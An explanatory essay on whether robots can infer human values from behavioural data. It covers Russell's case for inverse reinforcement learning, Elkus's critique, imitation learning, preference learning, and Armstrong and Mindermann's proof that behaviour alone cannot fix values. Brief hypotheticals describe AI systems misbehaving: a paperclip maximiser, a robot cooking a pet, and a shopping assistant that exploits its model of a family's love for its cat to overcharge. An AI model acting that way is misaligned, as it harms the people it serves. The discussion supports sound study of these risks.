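# Can Robots Learn Human Values from Large Datasets of Human Behaviour, and What Are the Risks?

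## What was proposed, and what would learning values mean?

Value learning is any method by which a machine infers what people value instead of being told. A value is something a person or group cares about and would weigh in choosing, such as a quiet evening, a clean kitchen or the safety of a child. The machine usually learns from behavioural data, which are records of what people did, chose, said or wrote. The idea appeals to people who build robots for homes and roads, because these robots meet far more situations than any programmer can list beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes robots as physical machines that sense the world and exert force on it, which includes self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners as well as humanoids.

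### The exchange of late 2015

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, described the problem to a general audience in *Stuart Russell on Why Moral Philosophy Will Be Big Business in Tech*, a late 2015 interview with the Californian public broadcaster KQED. He imagined a household robot that puts the family's cat in the oven because the children are hungry and the fridge is empty. Russell wanted such a robot "preloaded with a pretty good set of values" and supposed that manufacturers would buy these from a "values company". He admitted that nobody yet knew how to give a robot human values, but he expected money and effort to go into the problem because nobody will buy a robot that cooks a cat.

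The news site Quartz reported on the interview and put the question to Peter McOwan of Queen Mary University of London, who researched face perception to help develop socially aware robots. McOwan said programmers had already made mobile robots keep a comfortable distance from people, which he thought could count as a value. For anything more sophisticated, he proposed bringing together philosophers, psychologists, ethnographers and lay people, and turning what they said into "a series of rules".

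The reporter then writes, in a single sentence, that robots could also learn values by extracting patterns from large datasets of human behaviour. The sentence includes no quotation, method or named researcher, and nothing in the article links the idea to McOwan, whose quoted proposal was the rule-writing panel.

The reporter wrote that, according to McOwan, robots are "only dangerous if programmers are careless". In the quotation that follows, McOwan makes a weaker claim, calling bad programming "the biggest concern", where people test too little, build in too few safeguards, and produce a system that breaks some taboo. This leaves room for smaller concerns. Testing too little is also not always careless, since a diligent team may not know what to test for. The stronger claim is still worth examining, but it would be unfair to attribute it to McOwan.

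As a safeguard, he suggested that a robot unsure whether an animal belongs in the microwave can stop, beep and ask a person, much as people ask each other. This helps only if the robot is unsure when it should be.

A follow-up article in 2016, Quartz's *Can we trust robots to make moral decisions?*, presents roughly a choice between coding a moral law and teaching a learning machine by example. One project in the article does both, by turning a pattern that a machine found in expert verdicts into a written rule. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, worked on a case from elder care, in which a patient refuses advised treatment and the carer must decide whether to try to change the patient's mind. They gave their system the ethically right response in four scenarios, and it then gave appropriate answers in the remaining 14. From this Susan Anderson derived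 the principle that the carer should try to persuade the patient if refusal is likely to cause harm or to forfeit a considerable benefit. The result is small, and the method is not much like learning from a large record of what ordinary people do, because the system dealt with one type of dilemma, it started with duties such as preventing harm already coded in, and ethicists trained it.

### Russell's argument for optimism

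The cat story drew on a more careful argument, which Russell had published in January 2015 in an essay for Edge, an online forum for scientists and other intellectuals. He wrote that AI researchers had worked hard on machines that maximise a utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are, but had treated the function itself as somebody else's responsibility. A machine can therefore get better at maximising its function without making decisions that people would consider better. If its only goal is to make paper clips, it may invent extraordinary technology to turn all available matter into paper clips, and any ordinary person would still call that decision stupid.

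Russell's suggested remedy was inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. For example, a domestic robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and infers that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The robot learns that its owner wants coffee, without coming to want it itself, and uses that knowledge to decide what to do.

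Russell did not think this would be easy. He wrote that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", and that their values vary by region. He also said that nobody yet understood how much more dangerous a small error in a machine's values becomes as the machine becomes more capable. This uncertainty weakens the idea that only careless programmers produce dangerous robots, because careful people make small errors too.

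He gave five reasons for optimism despite these difficulties, though they are not equally strong. The first is the quantity of data, since most of what people have written or filmed concerns human actions and, "crucially", attitudes to those actions. In an interview that April, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said a machine could learn from "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". The Edge essay compares this to customary international law, which looks at what states customarily do when they act from a sense of obligation. The comparison is a good one, and it implies that a machine would need more than a log of behaviour. If a family eats at seven out of habit and feeds the cat at eight because it thinks it must, a kitchen camera would record two equally regular events but not which one the family felt obliged to do.

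The second reason is that machines can pool what they learn, to the extent that people share values. The third is that companies have a strong economic motive to get values right, since a company whose robot cooks a pet will lose its customers. This is persuasive for failures that buyers notice at once, but less so for harms that build up slowly or fall on someone who didn't buy the robot. Russell's fourth reason is that learning values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. He doesn't argue for this, and it is open to doubt. We can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but it isn't obvious what would show that a machine has the wrong idea of what its owner cares about.

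The fifth is really a design proposal. Engineers should make the machine averse to risk and give it very broad priors, so that it starts by treating a wide range of human values as possible. Before doing anything serious, it would hold a long conversation with people and study their history and literature. Russell gave only two reasons, the data and the economic incentive, in his shorter version of the case for Time, *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*.

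Russell put the difficulties more sharply in his 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He wrote that people's actions do not always reflect their values, and that some humans are "just plain evil" and robots should neither help nor emulate them. That is surely right, but a machine that learns what is good from human behaviour needs some way to tell which humans to leave out, and their behaviour alone cannot provide it.

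### Elkus's reply

Adam Elkus, writing in Slate in April 2016, called talk of robots learning human values "frustratingly circular". His argument goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs in which a design team translated a specialist's knowledge into facts and rules by hand. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1990 that every community has tacit knowledge that is difficult or impossible to represent fully in a computer. Society's expectations shape how people greet someone, pray, shop and write love letters, and computers get their apparent knowledge of such matters from the human setting around them. Elkus's example is a care robot for elderly people in Japan, which behaves acceptably only because its programmers understand Japanese society. On this view, any human values people find in the robot are the ones its programmers put there.

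Part of this does not apply to the dataset proposal. If much social knowledge is tacit, that is a problem for McOwan's panel, whose members can write down only what they can put into words. A record of ten thousand greetings shows how people greet each other whether or not anyone can state the rule. There is also nothing wrong with a machine getting its values from the people around it, as children do.

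The circle reappears at a different point, because somebody has to choose the records, decide which people in them are good examples, and judge whether the finished robot behaves acceptably. All of this requires values that the robot has not yet learned. Elkus asks whether a machine that learns from films would learn about American race relations from *The Birth of a Nation*, which celebrates the Ku Klux Klan. Russell could rightly answer that plenty of writing condemns the film, but someone must still decide how much weight to give that condemnation relative to the film, and counting documents is a poor way to do it.

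Elkus thought the larger problem was the political question of which humans should decide the values. Russell had told Quanta that where values conflict a machine might "err on the side of doing nothing", and conceded that this could be difficult. One difficulty is that doing nothing also has consequences people care about. For example, if a robot doesn't make dinner because the parents disagree about it, the children go hungry.

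### Values, norms and data in one household

Some of this disagreement comes from using "values" for several different things. The family with the cat is enough to separate them.

| Term | Meaning | In the household |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | A shared standard of what must, may or must not be done in a situation | Pets are not food |
| Descriptive data | Data that record what is or was the case, including what people did | The family ordered pizza on Friday |
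| Normative judgment | A verdict that something is right, wrong, required or forbidden | "It was wrong to leave the cat without water" |
| Normative rule | An explicit statement of what must or must not be done, which people give to the machine and it does not infer | "Never put an animal in the oven" |
| Policy | A rule that says which action an agent takes in each situation | On finding a spill, fetch a cloth |
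| Reward function | A function that gives each situation or action a number for how desirable it is | Dinner on time, 5; cat missing, −1,000 |
| Planner | The process, rational or not, that turns an agent's reward function into its behaviour | The father values sleep and drinks coffee at ten at night anyway |
| Imitation learning | Training a machine to do what people did in the same situation | The robot loads the dishwasher the way the mother does |
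| Is-ought gap | The point that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be done | The daughter always washes up; it does not follow that she ought to |

"Data on human behaviour" also covers at least four kinds of record. The simplest is a record of actions, such as camera footage of the mother lifting the cat off the stove. A record of choices includes the alternatives as well. If the robot has a list of what was in the cupboard, it can see that the family ordered a takeaway and left the last tin of tuna, which suggests the tuna was for the cat. The third kind is accounts of actions, such as diaries, novels, news reports and films. These cover far more of life than any camera does, but writers pick what is worth telling, so they rarely mention ordinary facts such as not cooking the cat. The fourth kind is judgments of actions, where someone says that a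 deed was kind, rude or unforgivable.

A record of someone's moral judgment is descriptive data about a normative judgment. "Grandmother said it was wrong" reports, truly or falsely, what grandmother said, and a machine can learn to predict her verdicts perfectly without settling whether she was right. This limitation applies even though judgments seem the obvious thing to train on if the aim is to learn values, as Russell's emphasis on attitudes also suggests.

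### Three things "learning values" could mean

A machine might learn values in the sense that it can predict them, or predict what people will do because of them. The World Economic Forum (2015) published a piece describing a hypothetical program that receives the same information about job applicants as a hiring manager and reproduces the manager's decisions. People could then infer what the manager really values, even if the manager cannot say. The program itself need only match the decisions, just as a program might predict the family's Friday pizza from the day of the week alone.

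Representing values is more demanding. The machine must have something, such as a reward function, that represents how much the family cares about the cat and how much it cares about dinner. It can then apply this to an evening unlike any in its records. Russell's coffee-watching robot is meant to do this.

Or the machine might act on values, so that its behaviour serves what people care about. This doesn't require the other two. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers know that the owner wants a clean floor, but the Roomba itself has no goals or values. It runs a procedure that the designers expect to work most of the time. When a kitten leaves a mess on the carpet, the Roomba smears it across the living room. A machine could also represent values without acting on them,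 which is more worrying. For example, a shopping assistant could accurately represent how much a family loves its cat and use that to overcharge for the cat's medicine.

A robot may learn from data to predict what people value without learning to act on those values, so evidence that it can predict them doesn't necessarily show that it will act on them.

Russell later proposed that machines learn to predict people's preferences, which is quite different from robots that come preloaded with values from a company. Nathan Gardels's Noema article *Human-Compatible AI* reprints a passage from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* that answers an unnamed critic, whose question matches Elkus's wording in Slate. Russell says he means "value" in the technical sense, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", and would rather speak of preferences. He argues that putting values into machines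 is a mistake, because getting them exactly right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He wants machines instead to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and to treat those predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

This rebuts the charge that Russell wants to impose his own morality on everyone, but it is less helpful when people's preferences conflict. Russell accepts that somebody must then make trade-offs, whether an AI system or the United Nations, and mentions a simple machine that adds up everyone's utilities. He also says that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief that requires killing them. Most people would agree with him. But adding up utilities and ranking the right to life above a religious belief are both normative rules that a human being has to choose, not predictions of what any particular person prefers.

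## How does a program extract values from behaviour?

A record of behaviour shows what people did but not why. Researchers have three main methods of turning such a record into something a robot can act on, and only two of them try to infer people's reasons. A household robot can illustrate all three. Over ten mornings, it watches its owner make coffee eight times and tea twice, with both in the cupboard every day.

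| Method | What goes in | What the program fits | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Situations, each with what a person did in it | A function from situations to actions | A policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The same records, plus a model of what each action leads to | Numbers for how desirable each situation or action is | A reward function, from which the program works out a policy |
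| Learning from pairwise choices | Pairs of options, each with a person's verdict on which is better | Numbers that make those verdicts likely | A reward function, and then a policy |

### Copying what people do

Imitation learning treats this as a prediction problem. Each morning is one example, consisting of a situation (the hour, the kitchen, the contents of the cupboard) and an action. The program adjusts its policy until the actions it predicts match the owner's as closely as possible. If the ten mornings all look alike to the robot, the best match is a policy that makes coffee with probability 0.8 and tea with probability 0.2. This policy reproduces how often the owner chooses each drink, but it doesn't represent the fact that the owner likes coffee.

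Imitating people is often sensible, because they can demonstrate many skills that they could never write down as rules. The roboticist J. Andrew Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, gives the example of an expert choosing footsteps for a walking robot on rough ground. He traces imitation learning back to a vehicle that learned in 1989 to steer from camera images.

Copying the owner is difficult because the robot's actions change what it sees next. Suppose making a drink takes T decisions, and the robot gets each one wrong with a small probability ε in situations that resemble its records. If it could always recover, it would make about Tε mistakes per drink. But one mistake may lead to a situation the owner was never in, such as a kettle lying on its side, where the robot has nothing to copy and will probably make another mistake. In the worst case, every later decision is also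 wrong, and the expected number of mistakes grows roughly as T²ε. At a 1% error rate, 20 decisions would then lead to about 2 mistakes per drink instead of 0.2, and 40 decisions to about 7 instead of 0.4.

Bagnell describes an example from a driving video game. A person drove round the track, and a program learned to predict the steering angle from the picture on the screen. It predicted almost as well on pictures kept out of its training as on those it had trained on, so it passed the usual check for a bad learner. But when the program drove, it failed three or four times a lap, and training it on more recordings of the human driver did not fix the problem.

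A method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the data differently. The program drives while the teacher records how they would have steered at each moment, but the car doesn't follow these corrections as it drives. The program then adds them to all the earlier examples, trains again on the whole collection and drives again. With the same number of examples from the teacher, failures soon fell to almost none per lap, because the examples now included what to do at the edge of the road.

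This counts against the simplest version of the proposal to learn from large datasets, since a recording only lets the robot watch. The evidence is limited because it comes from one simple learner in one game. The T²ε figure is also a worst case, and many kitchen mistakes, such as spilling a spoonful of sugar, don't lead to others. Still, a robot needs examples of recovery from its own mistakes, and recordings of skilled people seldom include those mistakes.

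### Inferring what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person is trying to get something, and infers what it is from their behaviour. Control engineers had worked on a version of this problem since the 1960s, and Stuart Russell posed it for machine learning in 1998. Andrew Ng and Russell offered three ways to solve it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000).

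Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability of reaching each state after taking each action. The program receives all this together with the person's behaviour, and assumes that the behaviour is optimal, so that no other policy would collect more reward over time. It then looks for rewards that would make this true. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out the condition that those rewards must meet:

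(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is the list of unknown rewards, one for each state. P₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other when the person acts as usual, and Pₐ is the same table for some other action a. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the total reward the person can expect from each state if they keep acting as usual. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ compares always taking the usual action with taking action a once and then returning to the usual one. For the behaviour to be optimal, the usual action must do at least as well as every alternative in every state.

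A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, and so do many others. Ng and Russell therefore had the program favour rewards under which the person's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and also favour small rewards, most of them zero. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then find the best candidate efficiently.

That version needs the person's complete policy. In the more realistic case, the program has only samples of behaviour, and the reward becomes a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state such as a car's speed. The program looks for weights under which the person's behaviour scores better than every policy it has tried so far. It then works out the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies already tried, and repeats. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also used a weighted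 sum of known features, for tasks in which it is hard to specify how much each consideration should count against the others.

None of this works well for the ten mornings. An owner who always acted optimally would make only the drink they preferred. If the mornings are otherwise alike, the only rewards that fit are ones that make coffee and tea exactly equal. The program would conclude that the owner has no preference, and would ignore the fact that they made coffee eight times and tea only twice.

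The usual remedy is to assume that people tend to choose what is better for them but don't always manage it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017) trace how the field came to this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues allowed the person's policy to be somewhat worse than the best one. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues introduced an approach that mostly replaced the earlier ones. It assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. A later form, maximum causal entropy, was the most popular kind of inverse reinforcement learning when Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer (2022) wrote *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

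For a single choice, this noisily rational model is:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a′))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and R(a) is the reward of that option. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Σ means a sum over every available option a′, including a itself, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to choosing the best option every time. When an action has later consequences, the formula replaces R(a) with the total reward the person can expect after taking it.

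Dividing the probability of coffee by that of tea makes the sum cancel:

P(coffee) / P(tea) = exp(β(R(coffee) − R(tea)))

The owner's record gives 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 on the left. With β = 1, the difference in reward must be ln 4, the power to which e must be raised to give 4, which is about 1.39. So the program infers that coffee is worth 1.39 more than tea. Only the difference matters, so the program can set tea at 0 and coffee at 1.39. The formula then gives coffee a probability of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, matching the record.

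The unit depends on β, which the programmers chose. With β = 2, the program would calculate from the same ten mornings that coffee is worth only 0.69 more than tea. The change doesn't affect a choice between coffee and tea, but it could matter if the robot had to weigh the owner's coffee against something measured on another scale, such as the price of a new tin.

Ten mornings also provide little evidence. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir showed how to combine the evidence with prior knowledge to get a probability distribution over reward functions instead of one best guess. For example, the robot might start by treating every long-run share of coffee, from none to all, as equally likely. After eight coffees and two teas, it would still assign a probability of about 3% to the owner preferring tea. A robot that tracks this uncertainty has some basis for deciding when to ask.

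A robot that maximises the inferred reward makes coffee every morning instead of reproducing the 80/20 split, because coffee's reward of 1.39 is higher than tea's 0. It in effect treats the two teas as slips, which would be an improvement if the owner had picked up the wrong tin when half asleep. But if the owner has tea after a bad night, both robots are wrong. The imitator serves tea on the right number of mornings but picks them at random, and the reward learner never serves it. Either could do better if its records included how the owner had slept.

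### The morning without coffee

On the eleventh morning the coffee has run out. If the imitator's policy depends only on the time of day, it still gives coffee a probability of 0.8, so on most such mornings the robot will try to make coffee from an empty tin and serve a cup of hot water. If the policy depends on the camera image, the empty tin is unlike anything in the training data, and nothing the robot has learned determines what it will do.

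The reward learner has a number for each drink and a model of what it can make from what is in the cupboard. With no coffee there, tea is the only option left, so the robot makes tea. This is why Ng and Russell called the reward function the most "transferable" definition of a task. Arora and Doshi likewise point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that even slight changes in the environment can make a copied policy unusable.

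The reward learner's advantage is real, but the example slightly overstates it. A programmer could tell the imitator to skip any drink it cannot make, and it would then make tea too, though somebody has to think of this beforehand. The reward learner also has numbers only for what was in its records. If the owner's daughter has since bought cocoa, the records of the ten mornings do not show whether the owner would prefer it to tea. They also do not show whether the owner would rather have the robot go out for more coffee. Features such as warmth, sweetness and caffeine help if the programmers picked the right ones. A robot that had learned how much the owner values each of these could at least guess about cocoa.

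### Asking which of two is better

The robot could also ask the owner whether they would rather have tea or cocoa. Asking about pairs helps because people find it easier to compare two things than to say how good one of them is, according to Stanford lecture slides on reward learning. People can also judge things they cannot do. The Gradient gives the example of a backflip. Most of us can tell a good one from a bad one, but few could demonstrate one for a robot to copy.

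The usual way of turning such answers into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers option A to option B as

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the noisily rational model again, with only two options and β = 1. The program starts with arbitrary rewards, uses the formula to predict each answer, and adjusts the rewards to reduce a penalty. The penalty for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual answer, so confident wrong predictions receive the largest penalties.

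Suppose the owner answers "coffee or tea?" ten times and chooses coffee eight times. The average penalty is 0.69 when the two drinks have equal rewards, 0.50 when coffee's reward is 1.39 higher, and 0.65 when it is 3 higher. The best fit is therefore a difference of 1.39, as before.

The model can also predict choices it has never observed. Suppose that the owner picks tea over cocoa three times out of four. Tea is then worth ln 3, or about 1.10, more than cocoa, which puts coffee 2.48 above cocoa. The model therefore predicts that the owner would choose coffee over cocoa 12 times out of 13.

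Such predictions need a chain of comparisons linking the options. If the robot has only asked the owner to choose between coffee and tea, and between toast and porridge, it cannot tell whether the owner would rather give up coffee or toast. The predictions also assume that a single scale of reward fits all the owner's answers. An owner who preferred tea in company but cocoa when alone would not fit a single scale.

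This method gives up part of the original idea, since people have to spend time answering questions and the program no longer learns only from what they did anyway. It is still widespread, and companies train chatbots in much the same way, using the judgements of many people at once, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Pooling several people's choices can produce values that fit none of them. Suppose the house has two adults and the robot didn't record who made which drink. The father may have made all eight coffees and the mother both teas. A difference of 1.39 would match the totals for the ten mornings exactly but fit neither parent, since he never chose tea and she never chose coffee. A single number for each drink also doesn't explain the choice. The mother may avoid coffee because it costs more or because it keeps her awake, and a robot would need to know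 which before buying a cheaper brand.

### Separating what a value means from how much it matters

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) tackles both problems by splitting the task in two. The program first learns what each value means in a particular setting, as a function that scores every option by how well it serves that value. The paper calls this function the value's grounding and assumes that everyone roughly agrees on it. The program then learns how much weight each agent gives each value, which the paper calls the agent's value system. An option's reward for an agent is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the agent's weight for that value.

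They illustrate this with a driver choosing between two routes. The short route through the congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The motorway takes slightly longer but burns much less fuel, and scores −2.1 for efficiency and −1.2 for sustainability. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway, and so takes the motorway. Someone who saw only this choice might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the driver cares more about fuel than about time.

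The program learns the groundings from pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Each comparison concerns only one value and records how much better one course of action serves it than another. The program then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find an agent's weights. It starts with some weights, calculates how often a noisily rational agent with those weights would take each action in each state, and adjusts the weights to bring these counts closer to the real agent's.

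Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In one, Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise chooses between actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. Its choices give some weight to professionalism, which means good firefighting practice, and some to proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. After 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned groundings agreed with the true ones on how to rank more than 98% of test pairs. The program also recovered the weights almost exactly, finding 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

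The other simulation, Roadworld, uses part of Shanghai's road network. Agents choose routes according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Sustainability here depends on fuel use, comfort on a penalty that rises with speed, and efficiency on travel time. The program learned the groundings almost perfectly, and its policies chose the same routes as the agents, except where routes tied. But the weights it learned were sometimes far from the agents' own. One agent gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, while the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

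Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so different weights can produce the same routes. This is an example of the general problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The wrong weights do no harm as long as this pattern holds. But if the city opened a road that was fast but used a lot of fuel, a robot that had wrongly learned to value saving fuel might avoid it, even when driving for someone who doesn't care about fuel.

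These results are encouraging for the algorithm, but they are weak evidence that it would work on people. The experimenters built the agents to maximise a weighted sum of values, which is what the program assumes agents do. When the program fitted the weights, they gave it each agent's complete policy rather than a limited sample of behaviour, such as ten mornings in a kitchen. They also supplied the list of values, so Elkus's point that the values come from the programmers still applies to that part.

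The group had already tried a related method on real people, though only for one-off choices. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two routes. A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of the choices. Sorting the travellers into three groups, each with its own weights, raised this to 84.5%, or about one more matched choice for every three travellers.

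The groups make some sense. The largest, with about 262 people, put nearly all its weight on comfort. Another 88 or so cared mainly about time, and business travellers were more than twice as common among them as in the whole sample. The remaining 38 cared mainly about cost, and a high share of them were on shopping trips. The program had no information about the purpose of anyone's trip when it formed the groups, so these patterns are decent evidence that the groups reflect real differences between people.

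The weight on comfort deserves more suspicion. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, the program could label either one as more comfortable. When it had to fit everyone with one set of weights, it put almost all the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that this freedom is the reason. If so, "comfort" partly meant whatever made the predictions correct. The same may be true for the largest group.

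In a follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extended the method to groups of agents who make long sequences of decisions. They used a smaller version of Firefighters with 15 simulated agents, and a Multivalued Car simulation in which 28 agents weigh reaching a destination against pedestrian safety and a comfortable ride. The program first learns from a fixed set of comparisons, then tries out its own policies and keeps asking the agents to compare the results.

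The new program matched 96.8% of the agents' preferences in Firefighters and 90.8% in Multivalued Car. It was less accurate about what the values meant in Multivalued Car, where its judgements of comfort matched the agents' in only 75% of comparisons. It sorted agents with 14 different value systems into four to six groups. In Firefighters, fewer than half of the groups' policies were among the best possible, although most came close.

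The older program, which learned only from the fixed comparisons, still matched 91.5% of the agents' preferences in Firefighters. But when Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained policies on the rewards it had learned, the policies were incompetent in both simulations, because those rewards were unreliable in situations that the comparisons had not covered. This is much the same failure as in Bagnell's driving game, except that here the program had learned rewards and not just actions to copy. Letting the learner act and having someone judge the results fixed the problem in both cases. People may be less willing than simulated agents to keep providing these judgements.

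## Does behaviour reveal what people value?

Any program that infers rewards has to assume something about how people's values affect what they do. This assumption was true by design in the simulated fires and road networks, but it may not be true of real people. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine can't learn anything about someone's values from their behaviour if it assumes nothing about how rational they are.

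### One record and two unknowns

They describe a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which contains all the person's foresight, habits, biases and mistakes. Together these give the person's policy, π:

p(R) = π

The robot observes a person's policy π and has to infer both their planner p and their reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case, in which the robot already knows π perfectly and so can predict what the person would do in any situation. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, since a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour regardless. But it means even a perfect record of behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

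Suppose the father of the household eats cake after dinner on eight nights out of ten and says he wants to stop. The noisily rational formula gives an 80% chance of cake if β is 1 and the reward for cake is 1.39 higher than for no cake. It gives the same chance if β is −1, meaning he tends to pick whatever is worse for him, and the reward for cake is 1.39 lower. Both explanations fit his choices equally well because the formula depends only on β times the reward difference, which is 1.39 in both cases. The robot should bake him a cake under the first explanation but throw the cake away under the second.

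The formula makes the same predictions if we change the sign of both β and every reward, so watching him for longer, offering him fruit or raising the price of cake would not settle the matter.

Even when people are rational, many reward functions can fit the same choices, as with the simulated drivers in Shanghai. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of a person who can be in three situations, with two possible actions in each. Three numbers describe their behaviour completely, but it takes 22 to describe their patience, preferences and beliefs. Watching the same person in different environments reduces this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments can be enough to find the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. If the planner is also unknown, no number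 of environments is enough.

### Three absurd explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly. If the record includes enough about each night to predict whether the father eats cake, the three explanations of his evenings are as follows.

| What he values | How he turns it into behaviour | What would serve him |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so every action scores 0 | He follows a fixed routine whatever the rewards | Nothing in particular |
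| Doing exactly what he does each night, which scores 1, while anything else scores 0 | He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Leaving his life exactly as it is |
| Avoiding exactly what he does each night, which scores −1, while anything else scores 0 | He always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stopping him from doing whatever he is about to do |

A robot that cannot tell such explanations apart could do a lot of harm. Its regret is the reward the person loses because the robot did not follow the best policy for their real reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use Everitt and colleagues' 2017 theorem that, whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function would make its regret at least half as large as the worst possible regret.

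For example, suppose the robot decides each night whether the father gets cake. Cake is worth either +1 or −1 to him, and going without is worth the opposite. If the robot serves cake every night and he would rather not have it, he loses 2 points a night compared with always getting what he prefers, which is the worst possible result. If it serves cake on alternate nights, he loses an average of 1 point a night whichever he prefers, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss.

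This impossibility result holds even if the machine is designed to favour simple explanations, as scientists do. That assumption is enough to avoid many other impossibility results in machine learning, but it doesn't rule out the explanations in the table, however silly they seem.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program that outputs a planner and a reward function needs only a little extra code to compute the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to that description, so they are about as short as an explanation can be.

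The correct explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. The correct explanation would have to include the exact size of this bias for each product, and of every other bias.

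Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't help distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function explain the father's behaviour, so do the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses it back, and adding the two minus signs makes the program only a few characters longer. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the explanations in the table, but it wouldn't exclude the reversed pair.

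Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the correct one is not. This gap makes little practical difference, because if the correct explanation were equally simple, a machine still couldn't use simplicity to identify it.

### Which assumption to add

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, such as what counts as roughly rational, and they compare this to the is-ought gap. These assumptions can be simple. Assuming that hardly anyone spends a whole life doing what he likes least is enough to rule out a father who hates everything he does. The real father is harder to interpret, because he may choose badly about cake even if he chooses sensibly about almost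 everything else.

The most common approach is to assume that people are nearly rational. This works well when they know what they want and are good at getting it. Rawat and Rust report that researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But in 2015, Evans and colleagues showed that a method that treats mistakes as random noise infers the wrong preferences when people repeat the same mistake. For example, if someone who wants to avoid cake eats it on eight nights out of ten, the method would probably infer that they prefer to eat it.

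Another idea is to learn how people err on tasks where we know what they are trying to do, and then allow for the same errors elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues (2025), whom Rawat and Rust cite, did something like the first step with professional tennis players. A server almost certainly wants to win the game, so the researchers could infer from the direction of each serve what the player believed about the chances of winning. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases in general from behaviour on similar tasks and, according to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

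We may also be wrong about the goal. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a strong hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She may call because she wants his money and her cards are good. Or she may call because she wants to flatter him by losing, and his confidence suggests that he will win. Since she calls in both cases, the move doesn't reveal her goal. The details of her reasoning could, but only if we knew what each part of it meant.

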